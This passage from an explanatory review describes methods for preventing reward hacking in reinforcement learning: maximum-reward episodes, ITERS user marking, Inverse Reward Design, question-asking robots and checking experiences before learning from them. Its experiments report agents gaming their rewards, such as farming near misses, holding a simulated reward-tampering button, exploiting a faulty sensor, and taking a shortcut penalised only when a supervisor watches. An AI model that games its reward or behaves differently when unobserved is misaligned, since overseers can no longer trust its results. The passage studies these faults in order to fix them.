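Huck and colleagues first added a rule that ended an episode if the worker stayed in the scanner's range for too long without a collision. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They then gave the worker no reward until the last step, when it received only the highest value from the episode. An episode with only near misses now earned less than 1, however many there were, while an episode with a collision still earned at least 100. They found no reward hacking in the runs with this reward.

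They also compared how long the simulations took. The table shows average times in hours and minutes for up to 20,000 episodes, and the reductions calculated from them.

| Starting position | Scanner range | Summed reward | Maximum reward | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | None | 47:47 | 33:49 | 29% |
| Crossing | 1.25 m | 42:13 | 34:23 | 19% |
| Crossing | 2 m | 47:50 | 25:34 | 47% |
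| Head-on | None | 64:43 | 52:40 | 19% |
| Head-on | 1.25 m | 77:03 | 42:47 | 44% |
| Head-on | 2 m | 48:44 | 28:28 | 42% |
| Robot behind worker | None | 52:51 | 37:24 | 29% |
| Robot behind worker | 1.25 m | 77:45 | 34:57 | 55% |
| Robot behind worker | 2 m | 50:16 | 19:41 | 61% |

These times are only indirect evidence that the worker stopped gaming its reward, because they also fell without a scanner, when the worker had no scanner stops to trigger. A collision ends the episode, so a worker that is better at colliding also shortens the simulation. The worker found more collisions than a randomly walking one in 24 of 27 comparisons with the maximum reward and in 19 of 27 with the summed reward.

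This repair suits tasks where a single moment matters, such as finding a collision. It wouldn't suit a delivery robot that has to keep clear of people for the whole trip, because one good moment would hide how it behaved the rest of the time. The repair also delays all reward until the end of the episode, which can slow learning.

### Marking bad behaviour

A designer who can recognise a fault but doesn't know how to write it into the reward can mark examples instead. Gajcin and colleagues developed a method for this called ITERS, which they tested on the grid agent that turns on the spot and on two other tasks. It works in rounds:

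1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps.
2. The user sees its ten highest-scoring episodes under the current reward.
3. The user marks a short stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains the choice by pointing to a feature, to the actions, or to a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".
4. A program makes 10,000 variations of the marked stretch. It keeps whatever the explanation names and randomises the rest.
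5. A neural network learns to predict how many times the user has marked behaviour like this. In the next round, the agent's reward includes a penalty equal to this prediction times a constant, λ.

The penalty therefore grows if the user marks the same behaviour again. On the grid, the best value of λ was 0.1. If the network has learned that the user marked turning three times, each further turn reduces the agent's reward by about 0.3, or nearly 30 over 100 steps. The trip across the grid reduces it by 7, so the agent should now make the trip.

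| Task | Missing from the reward | Behaviour marked | Marks needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Penalty for turning | Four turns in a row | 3 |
| Highway driving | Penalty for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123.33 |
| Stock management | Delivery costs | More than five orders in a week | 4.34 |

With the best λ for each task, the grid and stock-management agents performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. The driving agent's lane changes fell to the same number as those of an agent trained on the correct reward. Gajcin and colleagues attribute the much larger number of marks for driving to the many ways a car can change lanes too often.

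The result depended on λ, which the researchers set by hand, so ITERS doesn't eliminate trial and error. On the highway, a λ of 2 reduced the lane changes within 50 rounds, but 0.5 and 1 did not. On the grid, 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, probably because strong penalties also discouraged good actions.

All the marks came from a program that applied a fixed rule, so the experiments don't show how many a person would have to give. People get tired, overlook things and change their minds. They also have to be able to see the fault, which the people judging the hand in front of the camera could not. Still, ITERS needs much less from people than learning a whole reward from comparisons does, because the agent keeps the parts of the written reward that work.

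### Treating the written reward as evidence

All three repairs start after someone has noticed a fault. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) aims to help a robot cope with faults nobody has noticed yet. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant, but only for the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets that it might come across lava, so her reward doesn't penalise lava. A robot that optimises this reward as written may drive straight through lava. But there was no lava where she tested the robot, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot can't infer which of the two rewards she meant.

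Let w be a possible set of true weights for the types of ground, and let F be the average number of squares of each type that the robot crosses in the training environment under the written reward. The probability that w is what the designer meant is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·F) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the rewards she could have written. If the robot crosses 8 squares of dirt, 1 of grass and none of lava, then

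w·F = 8 × (weight of dirt) + 1 × (weight of grass) + 0 × (weight of lava)

The lava weight drops out of the calculation, so a value of −100 remains as probable as before. The robot then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and plans for the worst of them at each step. Some of these sets penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

The researchers tested this method on simulated maps. The training maps had only dirt and grass besides the target, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. The researchers also set up a version of reward hacking with two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but one of them mistook lava for the target. The literal robot drove to the lava, while the robot using the method went to the target that both sensors identified. The method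 worked less well when the robot saw the ground only through a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target.

A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unexpected things that are good. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot would go around a giant pot of gold just as it goes around the lava. Their method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to solve many planning problems, which takes a lot of computation in complicated environments.

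It also assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in training, so it is unsuitable for most of the robots in the earlier sections, which misbehaved in their training environments. The calculation would treat the grid agent's turning as evidence that the designer wanted it to turn. ITERS can correct this kind of fault, but only after someone has seen it.

*Inverse Reward Design* suggests that the robot could use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions instead of just being cautious.

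### A robot that asks what it has missed

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that asks such questions, although it learns its reward from demonstrations rather than a written formula. A person guides the robot's arm as it carries a cup across a table. The robot should keep the cup upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and people. Someone who concentrates on the cup may forget about the laptop, and the robot then can't tell whether the laptop matters.

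Their method, ASQ, looks at how much each feature varies between demonstrations:

1. A language model removes features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to a fork.
2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies. If the person was paying attention to the tilt of the cup, it will be similar every time, while the distance to the laptop may vary a lot.
3. It compares these figures with simulated demonstrations in which each feature did or did not matter, and works out which features the person most probably neglected.
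4. It names those features and asks for more demonstrations with them in mind.
5. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for the features it asked about and on the old ones for the rest.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations and could ask for up to five more. It generally recovered the true reward better than robots that asked about random features, and almost as well as one that already knew which features were missing.

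The researchers then tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, each person received either no information, a demonstration of what the robot had learned, or the name of the neglected feature. The quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no information and by 0.016 after the robot's demonstration. These changes are fractions of the true reward's range, so an improvement of 0.021 is small.

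Most of that improvement came from the last step of the method. Without the separate weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. The question is still useful, because a robot can justify the weighting only if it has told the person what to concentrate on. But the study doesn't clearly show that the question led people to give better demonstrations.

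People didn't find the task significantly easier when the robot named the feature, and only five of the 12 preferred having it do so. The researchers supplied the correct feature each time, so the user study didn't test whether the robot would find it by itself.

ASQ can ask only about features on its list. If nobody had listed the parcel's position on the tray, the delivery robot would never ask about it.

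### Checking an experience before learning from it

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) leave the faulty reward in place and control what the agent learns from it. Their agent first learns from data that contains no gaming. When it later receives a surprising reward, it estimates how learning from that experience would change its behaviour, and ignores the experience if the change looks bad by its current standards.

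Two neural networks supply those standards. One predicts the reward for each action, and the other predicts the return that follows. The check has four steps:

1. If the reward is close to the prediction, the agent keeps the experience and carries on.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps.
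3. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with the two prediction networks, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. If the copy that used the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience and starts a new episode.

If these scores are always within ε of the true return, an experience that passes the check can lower the true return by at most 2ε, though in practice nobody knows ε. In the worst case, the score is ε too high for one copy and ε too low for the other.

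One experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm that has to move its tip to a target. The usual reward penalises distance from the target and large motor forces. The researchers added a one-time bonus of 50 for keeping the tip in a small region for 15 steps, to represent holding down a button that tampers with the reward. An agent using TD3, a standard learning algorithm, consistently found the bonus once the target happened to lie in that region. With the check, the agent discarded those experiences, so its prediction network was never trained on the bonus. A policy of waiting in the region therefore scored badly whenever the target was elsewhere.

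In the Half Cheetah experiment, the added reward imitated a faulty speed sensor. When the robot's speed was above 6 and its front tip was below a height of −0.23, it received an extra reward of 1 for each millimetre the tip was below zero. If heights are in metres, the extra reward was at least 230 per step, far more than the robot earned for its speed. The agent with the check again avoided the exploit.

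The researchers ran each experiment ten times. On both tasks, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward, though its average on Half Cheetah was slightly lower. Training took 135 minutes instead of 75 on Reacher, and 272 minutes instead of 65 on Half Cheetah.

These two experiments don't show that the check is necessary, because an agent without it also matched the one trained on the true reward. This simpler agent, which used a reward model that the researchers stopped updating after the initial training, did so on five of the seven tasks in total, including these two. The check clearly helped in a grid task with a shortcut that was penalized only when a supervisor was present. The supervisor was always present in the initial data. On this task, the simpler agent's true performance collapsed, while the agent with the check performed as well as one trained on the true reward.

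The method also needs initial data without any gaming. Random movements were enough for Reacher and Half Cheetah because these movements rarely triggered the added rewards. Opryshko and colleagues point out that the check wouldn't have stopped the boat that circled for points if its reward model had already learned to value the targets. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't help the grid agent, which can discover within its first few random moves that turning carries no penalty.
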